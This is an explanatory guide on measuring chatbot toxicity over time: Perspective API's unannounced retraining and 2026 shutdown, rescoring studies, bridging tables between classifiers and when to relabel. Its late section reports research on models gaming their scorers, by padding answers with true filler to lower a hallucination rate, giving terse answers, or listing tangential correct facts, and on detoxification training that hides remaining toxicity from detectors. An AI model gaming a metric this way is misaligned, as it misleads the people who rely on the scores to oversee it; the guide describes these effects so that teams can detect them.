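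People should do this reading because larger models tend to repeat a small model's most confident errors. The sample also needs to include answers with very high confidence, even though reading them will seem pointless in most months. If the larger model judges the same 2,000 answers, for about $24, the team can combine these answers with labelled ones from the escalated group to check whether the threshold still meets its limit.

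## Keeping the metric comparable when the classifier changes, closes or becomes a target

A team that labels answers carefully every month can still publish a misleading trend if the classifier changes between measurements. As happened with Perspective API, a vendor may retrain the classifier without notice or shut it down, and developers may train a language model to get good scores from it, which makes the scores less informative.

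### Perspective's rise and closure

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Publishers such as the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers kept using Perspective partly because other researchers did. Two popular tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, relied on its scores, so anyone who wanted to compare a new model with older ones needed it too. Of the 241 papers in their survey, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested it as a classifier, and 18 critiqued it.

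Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions or letting users go back to an earlier one. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

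### The same texts, scored again

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of the unannounced retraining. The paper starts with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentences from web pages. The dataset's creators chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's score range and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and score the text it adds.

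The published scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again.

| | Published scores | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count as toxic (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences that score at least 0.75 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts classified as toxic fell by 46%, although the text had not changed. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

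Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Some sentences with swearwords inside longer words scored higher, such as one about "assloads of animated shorts", which rose from 0.14 to 0.60. These are extreme cases, and the rescoring alone cannot show whether Perspective had become more accurate overall. Even if it had, the old and new scores would not be comparable.

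#### A changed ranking

The HELM benchmark adds new language models over time. Each model kept the toxicity scores it received when it was added, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models.

HELM's main toxicity metric is the share of outputs that count as toxic. Its value changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. One of Microsoft's models stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because others overtook it. The least toxic models hardly moved. Most rank changes were among models with very similar scores, where a ranking means little even with a stable classifier.

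Retraining the classifier can also make a new method look better than it is. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, appeared only a few months before the rescoring and took the older methods' outputs and scores from an earlier study. After rescoring, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA looked worse relative to them than before.

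Rescoring only the new outputs creates another error. Researchers often kept the 2020 labels that divided the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. This made models look less toxic than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both prompts and outputs, presumably because the "toxic" group still contained harmless prompts such as the one about an IoT product.

Pozzobon and colleagues point out in the conference version of their paper that any hosted model without version numbers has the same problem. OpenAI's moderation service is a current example, since the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" can change.

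### What will remain after the closure

Nobody will be able to repeat this kind of check on Perspective from January 2027, so Hartmann and colleagues collected its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They recorded the date of each score because Perspective does not provide a version number. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but no texts, so users have to find the original datasets, some of which may no longer be complete.

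Developers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on a fixed set of texts. They can't use it to recover the version of Perspective that a 2021 study used, or to find out how Perspective would have scored text written next year.

Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a successor. Five are technical. The tool should have citable versions, document what it measures and where it stops being valid, account for context, reflect how much people agree about a text, and report its accuracy for each language. The other five concern governance. The tool should be independent of the systems it measures, open to inspection, defined with the communities it affects, continuously audited by outsiders, and funded by several institutions so that no single one can end it.

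They know of no classifier that meets even the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers only seven languages. The proposal is untested, and some of it would be hard to carry out. A tool that takes into account who is speaking to whom needs personal data, and nobody has found a lasting way to fund one. A handover does have a precedent, as Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

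Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the criticism of Perspective does not show it was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own tests for bias, so outsiders could find and document its faults. Closed competitors have published nothing comparable, so a team that switches to one because it has drawn less criticism may just be choosing a classifier that is harder to examine.

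### Replacing a classifier

Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend that Perspective's users move to language models, including decision models. Scores from different toxicity classifiers tend to correlate, but that is not enough to keep a metric comparable after such a switch. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found correlations on tweets of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. If a new classifier gave every text exactly half of its old score, the correlation would be perfect, but no text could pass a threshold of 0.7.

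#### Before the switch

For each result, a team should record the classifier's exact version, the threshold, the date and any text preparation steps, such as splitting. If the model is open, the team can keep its own copy. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a common tool for testing language models, is a good template for these records. Each of its tests has a version number that goes up with every change that breaks comparability, along with a date and a description.

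For a hosted classifier, the team also needs a control set of a few hundred fixed texts, which it rescores before every report. Because the texts never change, a change in their scores shows that the classifier has changed, whereas an alarm on live traffic could also be caused by a change in the text. The team should compare the scores text by text, since rises and falls can cancel out in the average. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set for benchmarks like HELM. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore all earlier models, or remove or mark the results they cannot update.

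The team should also keep the raw text of the answers, or a random sample if privacy rules limit storage. It can then rescore past months with the new classifier, which is better than converting the old rates.

#### A bridging table

The team runs the old and new classifiers on the same answers for at least a month. It has to set a new threshold for the new classifier, because a score of 0.7 from one has no fixed equivalent on the other's scale.

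Suppose 500 of 100,000 answers are toxic, and the old toxicity classifier in the running example flags 2,390 answers. The new one, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, flags 1,445. The bridging table divides the answers by type because the old classifier wrongly flags many harmless discussions of violence or prejudice.

| Type of answer | Answers | Old flags | New flags | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
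| Everyday talk | 90,000 | 1,703 | 1,300 | 0.76 |
| Discussion of violence or prejudice | 10,000 | 687 | 145 | 0.21 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,390 | 1,445 | 0.60 |

Multiplying all the old rates by 0.60 can create a false trend if the mix of answers has changed. Suppose a history course used the chatbot last spring, and such discussions made up 30% of the answers. The old classifier gave a rate of 3.39% then, which converts to 2.05%. The new classifier would have given 1.45%, the same as now. The converted series would show toxicity falling by almost a third since the spring, although the true rate was 0.5% throughout.

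Separate factors for the two types give the right rate for the spring, but they also fail for months when the prevalence of toxic answers was different. If 1% of answers had been toxic in an earlier month with the usual mix, the separate factors would give a converted rate of 1.72%, but the new classifier would have flagged 1.89%. The error arises because each factor combines correct flags and false alarms, and the two classifiers differ on each by a different amount. A bridging table is therefore a fallback for months whose texts the team no longer has.

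#### Labelling the disagreements

The next step is to find out which classifier is right when they differ. In this example, the overlap might look like this:

| | Answers | Actually toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 980 | 380 |
| Only the old classifier flags | 1,410 | 20 |
| Only the new classifier flags | 465 | 70 |
| Neither flags | 97,145 | 30 |

If people read 300 answers from each of the two middle rows, they will find about 4 toxic ones in the first sample and 45 in the second. The team can conclude that the new classifier catches about 50 more toxic answers and raises about 1,000 fewer false alarms. The middle rows are enough for this comparison because the classifiers are right or wrong together on all other answers. To estimate the true toxicity rate, people also have to label samples from the first and last rows.

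The team then publishes a chart that shows where the old series ends and the new one begins, with both plotted for the months in which they overlap. A note lists the two classifier versions, the thresholds and the labelling results. If the team has rescored earlier months, it can show them as a revised series next to the original. It should avoid releasing a new chatbot version in the same month, since readers could confuse the two changes.

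#### A trend created by the replacement

Replacing a classifier can badly distort a comparison. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5's labels for 1.25 million comments on news articles with labels from crowd workers. Haiku often labeled direct address as toxic. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

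The table shows the share of harmless comments that each labeller flagged. Detoxify's threshold was set to flag as many comments as the crowd did.

| Labeller | No "you" in the comment | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| A single crowd worker | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

People say "you" more often when they reply to each other, especially deep in a discussion. With each level of replies, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. When Yue replaced "you" with third-person words in a sample of the discussions, the distortion shrank by two thirds.

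Haiku flagged 43% of the comments that had four or more such words and no problems marked by any crowd worker, though the workers might have missed subtle rudeness.

None of the usual remedies removed the distortion. The Rogan–Gladen correction more than doubled the false rise, from 0.93 points to 2.02. An instruction that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also made the distortion larger. The distortion shrank when the threshold was raised until a version of Haiku flagged only as many comments as the crowd did.

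Overall agreement with people also didn't predict which model would find the same trend as the crowd. At the same flag rate, a version of Haiku agreed with the crowd better than the open model Gemma did (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling.

In a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, the word "you" did not make Haiku more likely to flag a harmless message. A chatbot team may therefore not have this problem, but it has to look for others by comparing error rates across the types of text in its own product.

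### When the score becomes the target

If the team in the running example withholds every answer that its toxicity classifier flags, the toxicity rate measured with the same classifier will be zero for the answers that users receive. Users will still receive 100 toxic answers, because the classifier doesn't flag them.

Training a chatbot on a classifier's score has a similar effect that is harder to notice. It makes answers with good scores more likely, whether they are harmless or harmful in ways the classifier misses. Choosing the best of many chatbot versions by the same score has a milder form of this effect. The chosen version may be less toxic, or the classifier may just flag fewer of its harmless answers by mistake.

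Developers used Perspective in several of these roles at once, to remove "toxic" text from training data, label examples for other classifiers and grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this hides its errors. If Perspective wrongly removes harmless text in African-American English from the training data, the model may learn the dialect less well, but Perspective's toxicity score will not show the loss. Welbl and colleagues used human ratings, which had played no part in the training, to find that most high scores after strong detoxification were false alarms.

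#### What recent experiments found

Training a model against a classifier can produce a real improvement. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained GPT-Neo, an old language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to get low scores from a small hate-speech classifier, then scored its outputs with that classifier and three others. For one of the two training targets, all four classifiers rated text from the new methods as far less toxic than text from a standard method. The size of the improvement was less certain, because one new method's average toxicity was about a quarter of the standard method's on one classifier and about a tenth on two others. Those two were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent classifiers.

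*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that training a language model against a text classifier reduced its toxicity but made what remained harder to detect from the model's internal states. The toxicity rate fell from 0.23 to 0.11, but new detectors that used those internal states had an AUC of only 0.77. When the model was trained against one such detector instead, the AUC of new detectors was 0.93, and with ten it was 0.99, but the toxicity rate fell only to 0.14 or 0.15.

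A model can also improve its fact-checking score without removing false claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, warns that a model can lower its hallucination rate by padding its answers. An answer with two false claims out of ten has a rate of 20%. Adding ten true but useless claims lowers the rate to 10%, though both false claims remain.

A model can also give shorter answers, since one correct fact gets the same perfect score as 50. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a third shortcut, taken by a model rewarded for both accuracy and detail. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The scores came from a large language model with web search, so a more capable checker does not prevent the problem.

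Adding a third reward, for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's, improved the results. Across six tests, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct facts without becoming less helpful.

#### A second measure

A team that trains on a score therefore needs a second measure that it does not use for training, filtering or choosing between versions. This measure should make different errors, so another classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments is a poor choice, as is a large model that repeats the small one's mistakes. Human labels on a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers are the safest option. If the rate measured by the classifier falls by half but the rate measured from human labels barely changes, the chatbot has mostly learned to avoid being flagged by the classifier.

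The second measure loses its independence if the team consults it too often. If developers try 30 versions and release the one with the best human ratings, that version's ratings will be partly due to luck. Human ratings of a fresh sample, collected after the choice, give a fair estimate.

### When to relabel and when to stop

Old labels lose their value when something they depended on changes.

| What has changed | What people should label |
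|---|---|
| The chatbot's version | Flagged and unflagged answers from both versions |
| The languages it serves | A separate sample in each new language, read by fluent speakers |
| Its users | A sample of answers to the new group |
| The policy | An old sample under both sets of rules, and a new one under the new rules |
| The classifier or its threshold | Answers on which old and new verdicts differ, plus some on which they agree |

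After a classifier is retrained for a new policy, it should also be tested on the kinds of text it already handled well. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, mentions the risk that moderation models lose earlier skills as they adapt to new rules.

Sometimes it is better to retire the metric. The classifier may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones in the team's own traffic, as with the guard models that Kim and colleagues tried on counselling sessions. Or the problem may have become too rare for the classifier to measure. If toxicity in the running example fell to 0.05%, the old classifier would give a rate of 2.04%, barely above the 2% it gives when nothing is toxic, so false alarms would cause nearly every later change.

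A team should also stop using a hosted score if the control set's scores keep changing and the vendor won't say why. A team that has trained its chatbot against a score for a long time can keep using that score for training but should report a different one. In each case, the team should publish the date of the change and the reason for it, and keep the old texts, scores and human labels to test the next classifier on.
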